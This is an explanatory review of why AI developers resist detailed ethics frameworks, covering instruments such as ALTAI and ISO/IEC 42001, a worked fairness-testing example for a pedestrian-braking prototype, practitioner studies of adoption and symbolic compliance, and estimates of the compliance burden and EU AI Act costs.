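# Why AI developers resist detailed ethics frameworks, and how such frameworks can be made workable

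## What do ethics frameworks ask of AI developers?

An AI ethics framework is a document or process that sets out what developers should do, check or record so that their systems are ethically acceptable. Governments, companies, standards bodies and research institutes have produced hundreds of them, most since the mid-2010s, ranging from one-page lists of values to statutes. A requirement is one specific thing that a framework obliges or urges a developer to do, such as running a test, keeping a record or getting an approval. The burden is the staff time, money and delay involved in meeting the requirements, plus any data or sales the developer gives up. Companies usually call this area of work responsible AI (RAI), which covers fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability.

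### How a team builds an AI product

Ethics requirements apply at particular stages of a product's development, so they are easier to follow with one product as an example. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied the European Union's ethics checklist to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car when a pedestrian is in the way. They imagined a supplier, "Company X", that would develop SMIRK and sell it to a car maker.

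The work starts with problem definition, in which a product manager and the customer decide what the system is for and where it has to work. The first version of SMIRK, for example, only had to handle a straight road, perfect conditions and a single pedestrian. Data engineers then collect pictures and have people label them. Machine-learning engineers or data scientists use the labelled pictures to train a model, which learns to recognise pedestrians from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In evaluation, the same engineers or a separate test team run the model on pictures that were not used in training and count the pedestrians it missed (false negatives) and those it reported on an empty road (false positives). A manager or executive decides whether to launch the product, often after lawyers have reviewed it. After launch, operations staff monitor the product and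 report problems to the engineers, though in a start-up two people may do all of these jobs.

Real projects often go back to earlier stages. Teams return to the data after a bad evaluation, and they add new models to products already on sale. Many teams also never train a model. *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026) describes a Norwegian second-hand marketplace whose technical lead said the company had built no foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which others build products) and had bought ready-made ones. Such a company still defines the problem and launches and monitors the product, but somebody else handles the data and the training.

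### From principles to instruments

The first frameworks consisted mostly of principles. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) counted more than 70 such documents published over three years by companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft, as well as by governments and academics. On 22 May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, announced that its 36 members and six other states had agreed on a set of AI principles. Three days later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released fifteen remarkably similar principles. In a review of 84 documents that Morley and colleagues cite, transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half, though no principle appeared in all of them.

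Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, thought this agreement was weaker than it looked. "Fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, meaning that reasonable people understand them differently. Two companies can therefore endorse the same principle, derive different requirements from it, and build incompatible products.

In his larger argument, Mittelstadt compared AI development with medicine, whose four classic principles closely resemble those in the AI documents. He argued that principles work tolerably well for doctors because doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a legal duty of loyalty, while a developer's company owes that duty to its shareholders. They also work because medicine has centuries of professional norms, licensing, courts, and the ethics committees, professional boards and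 case precedents that turn a principle into a decision on the ward. AI development had no real equivalent of any of these. Mittelstadt granted that hospitals and drug companies face commercial pressure too, but replied that they face it under strict regulation.

Of these gaps, only the lack of methods for turning principles into practice is a problem of vagueness. A more detailed document can help with that, but it doesn't help a developer whose employer wants something other than what the document recommends.

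Morley and colleagues focused on the missing methods, which they call the "how" as opposed to the "what". They cite a survey in which 79% of tech workers said they wanted practical resources for ethical questions. They reviewed 425 sources for existing tools and sorted these by five principles and seven stages of development. The tools were concentrated among statistical methods for explaining a model's outputs during testing, and very few were for deployment. Most came with little help on how to use them. Two years later, in *Operationalising AI ethics*, Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) asked 54 practitioners (people who build or manage AI systems) which resources they had and which they wanted. About 13% had used ethical design specifications, and 28% would have found them useful. For codes of conduct, the figures were closer, at about 20% and 24%. The sample is small and the survey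 spread by word of mouth, so the percentages are only indicative.

Meanwhile, more specific guidance was appearing. In 2019 the Alan Turing Institute, with two UK government bodies, published guidance on applying principles to the design and use of public-sector systems. It later expanded this into a series of workbooks, including *AI fairness* (2023). The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people from academia, industry and civil society, issued guidelines in April 2019 with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. After a pilot with more than 350 stakeholders, the group presented the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* on 17 July 2020, the checklist that Borg and colleagues later tried.

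Brey, Lundgren and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail in ethics requirements in *Guidelines for the Ethical Development of AI and Big Data Systems*. For example, "AI should be fair" is a high-level requirement, and "Avoid unfair bias" is an intermediate one. "Test the model for unequal error rates across groups" is operational, because it belongs to a particular step of the work. A specific operational requirement would name the test set, the person who runs the test and the result that blocks a release. Brey and colleagues wrote their guidelines at the operational level but conceded that system developers might not be able to use them directly, without training and a division of roles.

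*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found only limited evidence that the hundreds of ethics frameworks had affected how people design AI systems.

### The kinds of instrument and their size

Developers today meet roughly six kinds of instrument, and a large company may face all of them at once.

Principles state values. The Australian government's voluntary set has eight principles, including fairness, contestability and accountability. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) used this set as the basis for interviews with scientists and engineers. A checklist such as ALTAI turns values into questions about a particular system. *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023) lists sample questions, including whether the team has a "stop" button to abort an operation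 safely and whether it can trace which data led to a given decision.

An impact assessment, such as Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template, is a form in which a team records whom a system could harm, how, and what the team will do about it. A documentation template specifies what a team must write down about a finished model. The most common one is the model card, a short public or internal document on a model's purpose, test results and limits. These kinds of framework can overlap. For example, *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* lists a user-facing model card as one possible piece of evidence that a hospital system meets ALTAI's transparency requirement.

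Management standards concern the organisation more than the product. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes the policies, roles and reviews a company needs in order to manage AI, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance on similar topics, organised under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Laws are the last kind of framework, and the only kind developers must follow. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and arrange human oversight, or face fines.

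| Instrument | Kind | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's AI ethics principles | Principles | 8 principles |
| ALTAI | Checklist | 69 numbered questions, many with sub-questions |
| Microsoft's template | Impact assessment | Varies: a block of questions repeats for each intended use |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management standard | 38 controls in its annex |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary risk-management guidance | 72 subcategories, each an outcome to achieve |

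The figure for ALTAI comes from adding up the question numbers that Borg and colleagues use. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* (Amram, Cignoni and colleagues, 2022) gives 63, apparently for the pilot version. Both counts are a poor measure of work. Borg and colleagues judged about 18 of the 69 questions irrelevant to a driver-assistance system, including the whole part on society and the environment, and a team can dismiss those in an afternoon. But they answered several safety questions with a single line saying that Company X would obtain certification under the car industry's safety standards, which takes major engineering work.

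### One requirement, from first meeting to the road

In practice, fairness means testing for unequal error rates across groups. Borg and colleagues' planned answers to ALTAI's bias questions for SMIRK show what this involves, though it may look simple enough for one engineer to do in a spreadsheet.

During problem definition, someone has to choose which groups and which type of error to focus on. Company X would consult advocates for elderly people, wheelchair users, ethnic minorities and children, which requires meetings and people who can run them. The choice of error is not obvious. Participants in a hazard workshop concluded that SMIRK's main danger was braking unnecessarily, because a car behind might hit the vehicle, whereas a human driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed. Engineers who tune the model to reduce false alarms will tend to accept more misses, which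 put pedestrians at risk.

ALTAI also requires a definition of fairness but, as Borg and colleagues complain, offers no definitions to choose from. Company X settled on the absence of "unwanted bias" that systematically favours privileged groups. This definition is sensible, but a tester can't check a system against it without knowing, for example, whether a gap of two percentage points is acceptable.

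In other products, even choosing a measure of fairness is a dilemma. Suppose a lender's model flags likely defaulters. In group A, 200 of 1,000 applicants would default; in group B, 100 of 1,000 would. The model catches 80% of the defaulters in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the good payers, so its error rates are the same for both groups. In group A it flags 160 defaulters and 80 good payers, so two-thirds of its flags are right. In group B it flags 80 defaulters and 90 good payers, so more than half of its flags are wrong. An applicant from group B could reasonably call that unfair. Engineering skill can't settle whether the lender owes people equal error rates or equally reliable flags, so someone with the authority to decide has to choose.

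The next difficulty is getting the data to compare groups, since the team needs to know who is in each one. CSIRO's *Collect demographic data from users to aid bias monitoring* (2023), from Australia's national science agency, advises developers to document attributes such as age and gender when they gather data. Pedestrians do not provide this information, so for SMIRK a person would have to guess it from the picture. Company X also planned to anonymise faces automatically, partly to improve fairness by hiding protected attributes from the model, but this would also hide some of them from the tester.

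Representative data can also include too few people from a small group to measure a model's error rate for them precisely. Company X wanted data that mirrored the EU population. If one pedestrian in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a representative test set of 20,000 pictures contains 200 of them. If the model misses 20 of those, or 10%, the 95% margin of error is about four points either way, so the true rate could be anything from 6% to 14%. A team that measured 7% for everybody else could not tell whether the gap was real. Narrowing the margin to one point takes about 3,500 pictures of wheelchair users, which the team would have to collect or generate in a simulator that may not resemble a real street. At half a minute per picture, labelling the original 20,000 would also take one person more than four weeks of working time.

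The test itself is quick. Company X would use AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit from IBM, which takes very little computation compared with training the model. Reading the output requires some knowledge of statistics. If there is a gap, the engineers may add pictures and retrain the model. Borg and colleagues point to a well-known problem in machine learning, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Extra pictures of wheelchair users can change how the model behaves towards everyone else, so the team has to repeat its other tests. It then has to write up the sources of bias it found, what it did about them and how well that worked, as CSIRO's *Implement inclusive tech governance practices* (2023) recommends.

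At launch, a manager may have to weigh a three-point gap in a bias test against a delivery date. The manager can ship the system, delay it, or restrict the conditions in which it operates. According to the White House's *Algorithmic discrimination protections*, some companies have made bias testing part of their launch procedures, and the results have sometimes led them to change a product or not launch it.

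Monitoring means repeating the whole exercise with less control over the data. CSIRO (2023) recommends collecting users' age and gender identity for this monitoring, and recommends that the organisation deploying a system test it again in its own setting. The first version of SMIRK that Company X would release has no network connection, so it could not send back pictures from the road. Drivers would have to report bias to the car maker, which would then have to pass the reports to the supplier.

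A company that bought its model may not get nearly this far. Tokas and colleagues studied a marketplace whose recommender uses customers' demographic characteristics, but they had no access to its training data or to any bias analysis. Three of the researchers and the company each filled in ALTAI separately, relying partly on guesses. Their fairness scores ranged from zero to about 3, and the highest score anyone gave for anything was about 4.

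A principle of fairness would have required no work from Company X. The one-line requirement gives its testers a test to run, which needs group labels, a few thousand unusual pictures and a threshold that someone must be ready to defend. The company must also repeat the test after every retraining and make an arrangement with the car maker about complaints. All this work covers part of one subsection of a 69-question list, and somebody at the company needs the time to do it.

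## What do development teams do with ethics frameworks, and why do many resist them?

Since 2019, researchers have questioned thousands of practitioners about what happens to ethics requirements inside companies. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 of these studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed papers that had appeared by August 2025 and drew on direct contact with people who build AI in industry.

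Some of the findings are encouraging. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work until a researcher raised it, and those who discovered a bias sometimes did so "by happenstance". In studies since 2023, practitioners describe in-house procedures for fairness testing, colleagues who specialise in responsible AI, and free toolkits, which few practitioners knew of before 2022, that they have adapted to their own products. Some companies now count good documentation of a model's test results towards a practitioner's performance targets.

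But more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give this work a lower priority than the rest of AI development, and more than 100 report that the guidance is too abstract to use. Both complaints continue in the recent papers. Bughin's 2024 survey of more than 1,000 executives in the US and Europe, cited by Deng and colleagues, found that companies still struggled to apply large technology firms' published guidelines, largely because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of development.

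Deng and colleagues call practitioners aware if they recognise that responsible AI exists and matters to their organisation. This definition doesn't cover how much they or their employer value it relative to speed or accuracy. A company can make progress by hiring a fairness specialist and publishing a policy, and still refuse to delay a launch.

The counts measure how many papers mention a problem, not how many teams have it. Most of the papers (106) relied on interviews, with an average of 27 people each. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers study people in the setting of their own work, and only two ran controlled experiments. So the evidence is mostly what practitioners say they do, and people who volunteer for an interview about ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues. Most participants were American or European, and only nine papers included anyone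 from Asia. Most of the papers are also about models that classify or predict, and Deng and colleagues think it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI or to labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that qualified for the review.

The improvement over time is less certain than the complaints, because the later studies mostly questioned different people. One later study, by Smith and colleagues, interviewed specialists in AI fairness, who could be expected to have procedures for testing it. The best evidence on this point comes from Vaast, who in 2023 went back to 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020. They perceived a general shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

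Two other studies, five years apart, give a rough idea of the change. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*. All six said that ethics was useful to their organisation but that their AI development practices did not take it into account. For *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in the late summer of 2024, 307 of whom had experience of developing AI. About 68% of those 307 said they "always" or "often" considered ethics principles in their work. But considering a principle takes much less effort than running a test, and two-thirds of the respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

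Findings conflict even on practitioners' awareness. Deng and colleagues report that European practitioners are consistently more aware than others, which they attribute to EU regulation. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, Europeans were on average the least familiar with every principle except privacy, although the regional difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

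### Adopted, adapted or ignored

Treating ethics requirements as routine is efficient as long as the rules cover whatever goes wrong. Vakkuri and colleagues visited one company that worked this way, a healthcare software maker with fewer than 25 employees. Its development lead said that strict regulation and in-house quality measures made these matters "pretty much come as a given". Yet the lead, like everyone else, answered no to the question about ethics in development, and admitted that the team thought about ethics even less because the rules were already so clear.

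Where no law prescribes a process, teams seem to adopt requirements most readily if they resemble ordinary engineering. When Baldwin and colleagues asked experienced respondents how they reduced ethical risks, the most common answers were cleaning data, monitoring performance, and testing. Impact assessments, contingency plans, and work with outside experts were among the least common.

Other teams adapt a framework before they use it. A general checklist has to suit a hospital, a bank and a music service, so it fits none of them very well. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how practitioners rewrite a fairness checklist that members of the same Microsoft team had developed earlier. Its items range from picturing the system's role in society, including everyone it will affect, to testing a prototype with diverse users and breaking the results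 down by group. The preamble told users to customise the checklist, but Madaio and colleagues point out that such documents rarely specify who should do that or how.

Madaio and colleagues worked with 13 practitioners from seven organisations, including data scientists, product managers, a designer and a sales specialist. To meet the checklist item on diverse users, for example, a team that makes text-prediction software would have to decide which languages and dialects to cover, find testers who speak them, agree on test dates with the product manager, and persuade colleagues that the delay is worthwhile. Sociologists call this articulation work, meaning the planning, coordination and negotiation that let other work go ahead. Madaio and colleagues found that employers and coworkers undervalued it and often didn't recognise it as responsible AI work.

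Rewriting the checklist could also help a team agree on priorities and develop a shared vocabulary for fairness, but it led to disputes about who owned the process. An adapted framework can also fail when a team reuses it. Madaio and colleagues recall a team that had adapted a template for documenting one dataset and reused it for a second, which the team believed to be similar. The reused version lacked sections that were highly relevant to the second dataset.

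Madaio and colleagues recruited people already experienced with fairness problems, so their study shows how willing practitioners adapt a framework. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed less willing practitioners. The researchers spent much of 2023 with a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI processes. They sat in on about 22 hours of governance meetings, project meetings and working sessions, and interviewed five people.

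The governance team was made up of champions, practitioners who promote responsible AI out of conviction or because it is their job. They provided most of what critics of vague principles ask for: templates with step-by-step instructions, training based on good practice elsewhere, and one-to-one coaching for data scientists. Most of the data scientists were non-champions, who had neither the conviction nor the role, and this help had little effect on them. One completed only the data sources section of a system design template, which helped with her immediate task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made them mandatory. One team completed the templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. In the project meetings that governance staff attended, responsible AI came up once,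 in passing.

The team that filled in its templates for clients is a clear case of symbolic compliance, in which an organisation has the forms, roles or committees that a rule requires without changing what it builds. Someone who saw only the finished paperwork could have thought the team had adopted the framework, and an interviewer might have thought so too. These observations are therefore valuable, even though they come from a single organisation and the researchers, who were not allowed to record, relied on handwritten or typed notes. Nahar and colleagues had come to improve the templates, but they concluded that the practitioners' lack of interest was the more pressing problem. They went on to test a different remedy, stories of harm written about each practitioner's own system.

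### Reasons for resistance

Practitioners resist ethics frameworks for five main reasons: they have no time, they lack the skill, they think the framework doesn't apply to their model, they think someone else is responsible, or they disagree with the aim. One person can have several reasons at once. The differences matter because the usual proposal, to cut the number of requirements or the paperwork for each, would help with some of these reasons much more than others.

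#### No time

Griffin, Green and Welie (2024), in *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*, interviewed 40 developers from around the world, recruited through LinkedIn in 2022. The developers weren't asked about obstacles, but speed to market was among those they mentioned most often. A data scientist said that "there is no time to think of ethics" and that people only asked whether they were complying with the relevant law. If they were, "it's a mad race". A machine-learning engineer found it hard to apply ethics after struggling for six hours to get a software package running.

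Many of the papers Deng and colleagues reviewed include the complaint that people who test for bias or privacy problems often have to work to a timetable that a product team has already set, so they make only superficial checks. The pressure is worse in start-ups, which rarely have anyone whose main job is responsible AI.

A lighter framework would help, since a form with 20 questions takes less time than one with 69, but a shorter form doesn't change the product when the company won't let developers fix a problem they have already found. One developer told Griffin and colleagues about an ethical problem with a known solution. The company didn't allow the developer to carry out the solution because it had made commitments to customers, and the discussion turned to how to make the product "look good on paper" and still release it on time.

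"No time" is also a polite way to say that something else matters more. One way to check is to reduce the work and see whether people then do it. The governance team that Nahar and colleagues observed came close to this. It prepared the templates and sat with data scientists as they worked through them, but the data scientists still did the minimum. They had client deadlines throughout, so lack of time may still have been the reason, but the result suggests that cutting the hours is not enough by itself.

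#### No relevant skill

Of the 40 developers in Griffin and colleagues' study, 27 had been unsure at some point in the previous five years about the ethical thing to do with a dataset or model. When they described where they had gone for help, or would go, 15 named colleagues, 11 named managers and nine said there was nowhere to go. Nobody had consulted an ethics code or said they would, although close to 100 existed. Eleven had received no ethics training. Sixteen had received some at work, but it covered only research integrity, data security and privacy.

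Much of the missing skill is technical, so general advice on ethics would not fill the gap. Several studies in Deng and colleagues' review found that practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits didn't understand the difference between measures such as equal opportunity and disparate impact. The difference matters for the lender in the earlier example, whose model wrongly flags 10% of the good payers in each group. If the lender refuses everybody the model flags, 90% of good payers in each group get a loan, so the model passes a test of equal opportunity. But the lender approves 76% of all applicants in group A and 83% in group B. A test of disparate impact compares these approval rates and reveals the gap.

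An engineer who runs both tests without understanding them can report whichever looks better. Balayn and colleagues (2023), whose study is part of the review, found many practitioners doing something similar. They applied every measure in a toolkit and used the results to argue that the model was fair. In a study by Deng and other colleagues (2022), participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex from the data, but a model can often infer a person's sex from the other columns.

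In several of the surveys that Deng and colleagues reviewed, lack of knowledge was the biggest obstacle practitioners named. A lighter framework could reduce this obstacle by dropping the requirements that need the most expertise, but those include many of the most informative tests. Cutting explanations to shorten the framework would leave people without that expertise worse off. Baldwin and colleagues asked developers which resources would help them. About 60% chose access to guidelines and best practices, and 55% chose working with ethicists and legal experts. Continuing education was the least popular option, at 39%.

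Griffin and colleagues noticed a similar reluctance. All 38 developers they asked agreed that people in their field should have some ethics training. Yet one recalled that many fellow students "would have blown off that class", and most of the developers wanted experts to help them during their ordinary work instead. They were asking for more support with each requirement, which costs money even if it saves developers time.

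Knowledge of ethics principles also does not fully explain how often people consider them. In Baldwin and colleagues' data, a respondent's role explained only about 3% of the variation in familiarity with the principles, but about 16% of the variation in how often people considered them. Some jobs apparently come with an expectation that people will think about ethics, however much they know about it.

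#### "This does not apply to my model"

After several project meetings, Nahar and colleagues asked a data scientist whether the project raised any concerns about responsible AI. The data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The researchers suspect this is partly because news coverage presents fairness mainly as a matter of gender and race, so practitioners whose data contain neither conclude that they have nothing to worry about and overlook privacy, safety and bias against other groups. This is conjecture, but it fits what the researchers saw. A team building the pedestrian detector SMIRK could reason the same way. Because its images have no labels for race or gender, the team could dismiss fairness questions and never find out how often the system misses people in wheelchairs.

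Sometimes the word "ethics" is itself an obstacle. In an interview with Vakkuri and colleagues, the chief technology officer of a small industrial software company reported avoiding the word as much as possible, because everyone understands it differently and people can decide that it's irrelevant to their work. Another interviewee thought that AI was not yet advanced enough to need deep ethical consideration, except perhaps at Google and a few similar companies. All the interviewees nevertheless had concerns about transparency, predictability or responsibility when the researchers asked about these issues in practical terms.

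Developers who object that a framework's questions are irrelevant to their product are often right. Borg and colleagues judged about a quarter of ALTAI's questions irrelevant to SMIRK, and a team that has to answer such questions will reasonably suspect that the rest are a waste of time too. Abstract guidance has a similar effect, because developers who can't connect a principle to any part of their product may assume it applies to some other product. Removing the irrelevant questions from a framework would directly address this objection.

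The difficulty is deciding who should remove questions from the list. Borg and colleagues went through it question by question and gave reasons, but the data scientist whom Nahar and colleagues questioned answered without further reflection. If a lighter framework begins by asking teams whether their project raises ethical concerns, and excuses everyone who answers no, that data scientist will have nothing more to do. The work can therefore be reduced safely only if the first few questions ask for facts, such as who will use the system and what happens to them if it is wrong, or if somebody outside the team checks the answers.

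#### Somebody else is responsible

For *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little human oversight. Each interviewee worked through three invented cases. In one, an agent assigns jobs to field workers based on their past performance, location and availability, and customers use the results to decide on bonuses and promotions. The agent turns out to favour men, younger workers and people without children.

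Most interviewees rarely weighed values such as fairness and privacy against each other, though the researchers had expected them to. Some reasoned mainly from the law, business interests and the customer's freedom to choose. Others concentrated on technical safeguards and human review. A few focused on what was morally right, including a product manager who said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong". Most interviewees reasoned the same way from case to case.

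Interviewees who started from the customer tended to treat the agent as a neutral tool. A software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" (OneNote is Microsoft's note-taking program.) A product manager said, more mildly, that customers are often closer to the decision. The study interviewed 11 people, used invented cases and had a co-author at Microsoft, so it can show that practitioners hold this view but not how many do. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, a manager similarly wrote that the company builds what the client requires and "we cannot control the end usage".

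The comparison with OneNote fits the scheduling agent poorly, because the agent chooses the workers itself, though it fits general-purpose software that does what the user tells it. The developer can test for the pattern before the sale, whereas the customer may not notice it until employees complain. In the invented case, an engineer even knows how to change the algorithm, with some loss of efficiency.

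Responsibility can also be hard to assign when no one is trying to avoid it. In the supply chains Deng and colleagues describe, the company that trains a general model can't see its eventual users' data, and the company that builds the product can't see how the model was made. Each can truthfully say that the other has the information a requirement calls for. The Norwegian marketplace that Tokas and colleagues studied was in the product builder's position.

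People also pass responsibility to others within their company. Baldwin and colleagues asked requirements analysts, who write down what a system must do, whether their companies carried out risk assessments. One replied that "another unit is responsible". But when the researchers asked managers who was responsible for following ethics principles, 64% named the development team, 64% named senior management, and only 43% named the legal department or an ethics committee.

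Making a framework lighter doesn't address any of this, because a person who thinks a task belongs to somebody else will leave even a short form blank. More detail might help if it named who is responsible for each requirement. A developer in Griffin and colleagues' study blamed a lack of rules for a similar problem on online platforms. Nobody tells the platforms which misinformation to remove, the developer said, so "the onus is on the consumer to just deal with it".

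#### Disagreement with the aim

Some practitioners understand what a framework requires and could comply, but think doing so would be a mistake. A deep-learning specialist told Griffin and colleagues that some developers believe releasing a model serves the greater good, and question whether it is ethical to hold it back "when it could be out in the world to save lives". A roboticist in the same study preferred to get the science working first and make the system more ethical later.

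These arguments can be right. If a diagnostic model saves lives, some patients will die because of each month that review delays it. But this argument holds only if the model works for the patients who will rely on it, and testing it separately on each patient group is one way to find out. The roboticist's plan depends on later changes being practical, and they may not be if the team has to repeat its other tests after every retraining.

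Surveys suggest that only a minority of practitioners openly disagree with ethics frameworks. Baldwin and colleagues asked requirements analysts how ethics requirements affected their projects. Of the 34 who answered, 20 said the requirements improved the outcome and 10 said they hindered it, nine of them only "somewhat". With so few answers, the true share for "hindered" could plausibly be anywhere between about a sixth and almost a half, even if the sample were perfectly random. A quarter of all the survey's respondents thought government initiatives on AI had a negative effect on their work, and about half of those were mainly worried about innovation. The true numbers could be higher, since people who think AI ethics is a waste of time have less reason to complete a survey about it.

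A lighter framework would satisfy some of these critics. Those who object mainly to delay should object less to a review that takes two days instead of two months. Those who think the requirement itself is pointless may well comply because doing so now takes less effort, but they have no more reason than before to change the product.

In academic publishing, some journals and conferences ask for an ethics statement, a light requirement that a few sentences can meet. Baldwin and colleagues asked twelve AI researchers what they considered when writing one. One replied, "Honestly I lie", and explained that the statement was always the same two sentences, reworded, saying that the work posed no risk at all. The researcher called the section "an annoyance at best" and said that nobody considered the actual risk.

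## How much work does a detailed framework create, and who bears it?

An estimate of how much time a framework takes makes it easier to judge the complaint that there is no time for ethics. The burden has five parts. The first is set-up, the work a company does before it assesses any product, which includes writing its rules, preparing templates, training staff and deciding who approves what. The second is the time a team spends meeting the requirements for each product. The third is updates, because retraining a model or putting it to a new use makes some of the earlier answers out of date. The fourth is delay, and the fifth is the options a company gives up, such as data or sales.

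### A formula for the hours

A simple formula covers set-up, the work per system and updates:

B = F + N × q × t × (1 + u × r)

B is the number of hours a company spends on the framework in a year, F is the set-up hours, and N is the number of AI systems. Each system has q requirements, which take an average of t hours each. The company updates each system u times a year and redoes a share r of the work each time.

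Suppose, for illustration, that set-up takes 800 hours and the framework has 100 requirements that take half an hour each. A team needs 50 hours to work through the framework once. If it updates the system twice a year and redoes 30% of the work each time, it needs another 30 hours, bringing its total to 80.

| | Firm with 40 systems | Start-up with one system |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 800 hours | 800 hours |
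| First pass through the requirements | 2,000 hours | 50 hours |
| Updates | 1,200 hours | 30 hours |
| Total | 4,000 hours | 880 hours |
| Total per system | 100 hours | 880 hours |

The start-up spends nearly nine times as many hours per system as the large firm, and about 91% of its hours go on set-up. A shorter checklist would therefore save it little time. Halving the number of requirements would cut the large firm's total from 4,000 hours to 2,400, but would cut the start-up's only from 880 to 840. If ready-made rules and training halved the set-up hours, the start-up's total would fall to 480 hours and the large firm's to 3,600.

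The result also depends heavily on how often systems are updated. A team that releases a new version every two weeks and still redoes 30% of the work each time needs 440 hours per system instead of 80. The firm with 40 systems would then spend 18,400 hours a year.

The formula is crude. It counts all of the set-up in one year, so it describes a company's first year with a framework. In later years the company would only have to keep its rules and training up to date. The formula also leaves out lawyers' and auditors' fees, and any time a team saves by using what it learned from earlier systems. Nor does it show how much the work varies between requirements. Labelling 20,000 pictures for the pedestrian detector SMIRK would take one person about 167 hours. If one of the 100 requirements is a test that needs this much labelling, the first pass takes about 216 hours instead of 50.

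Counting only hours leaves out delay and lost options, which can easily cost more. The start-up's 880 hours come to about €35,000 at €40 an hour, the rate in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) on simplifying EU digital law. If the start-up spends €100,000 a month on salaries and rent, waiting a month for an approval before its first sale would cost it nearly three times as much as the work.

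A detailed framework may lead a developer to give up a whole market. According to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. Meta may have had other reasons too, but a count of hours spent on compliance would not include any sales lost this way.

### What the EU AI Act might cost

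The best-known cost estimates concern the EU's AI Act, and most of them draw on one study. In late 2020, the Brussels think tank CEPS, with ICF and Wavestone, estimated for the European Commission what the planned law would cost companies. Mueller used that work to calculate much higher totals in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank. He also calculated that a small business with one high-risk product could pay up to €400,000, or about 40% of its profits.

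*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021) is a reply from the team behind the study. The study had put the cost of compliance at up to 17% of the spending on an AI system, and the reply says Mueller probably multiplied all European AI investment by that figure. But most of the law's requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. Correcting for that alone reduces the €31 billion to about €3 billion. Even for a high-risk system, the 17% applied only to a company that met none of the requirements already, and most companies would, for example, check their system's accuracy anyway.

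CEPS had a weaker case on the €400,000 figure. It traced the figure to its own estimates for a quality management system, the documented procedures by which a company controls how it designs, tests and corrects its products. Setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would cost €71,400 a year. Mueller had apparently added the highest setup cost to one year's maintenance. CEPS objected that a company pays the full amount only if it has no such system, and that later products can share it. That is true, but a new company is quite likely to have no such system and no later products.

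The Commission left this cost out of its estimate. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff explained that most companies making AI systems already had quality management, so including the cost would be "misleading". Leaving it out is reasonable when estimating a total for the whole economy, but that total is little help in judging the burden on the companies that would pay the most. At €40 an hour, €193,000 would buy more than 4,800 hours of work, six times the set-up time in the illustrative example. Mueller thought the dispute was mainly about how many systems would count as high-risk. CEPS agreed that people could reasonably challenge its 10% figure.

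The totals for the whole economy also differ widely. The Commission originally estimated at most €100 million to €500 million a year for providers of high-risk systems, plus about €100 million for verification. Mueller's figure for 2025 was €10.9 billion, at least 18 times as much.

Percentages can also mislead, because they depend on how much the system costs to build. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) cites a Commission estimate that certifying one system would cost €16,800 to €23,000, or 10–14% of its development cost, which implies a system that costs about €165,000 to build. For the largest labs' general-purpose models, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put compliance costs at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in each model. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and Mueller was arguing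 against the draft law, but the two percentages don't contradict each other, because a fixed amount of paperwork takes up a smaller share of a larger budget.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still repeats the old figures, as "up to" 17% and as €400,000 for "some types of AI systems". Neither figure is wrong as a maximum, but readers would not learn how few companies the figures apply to.

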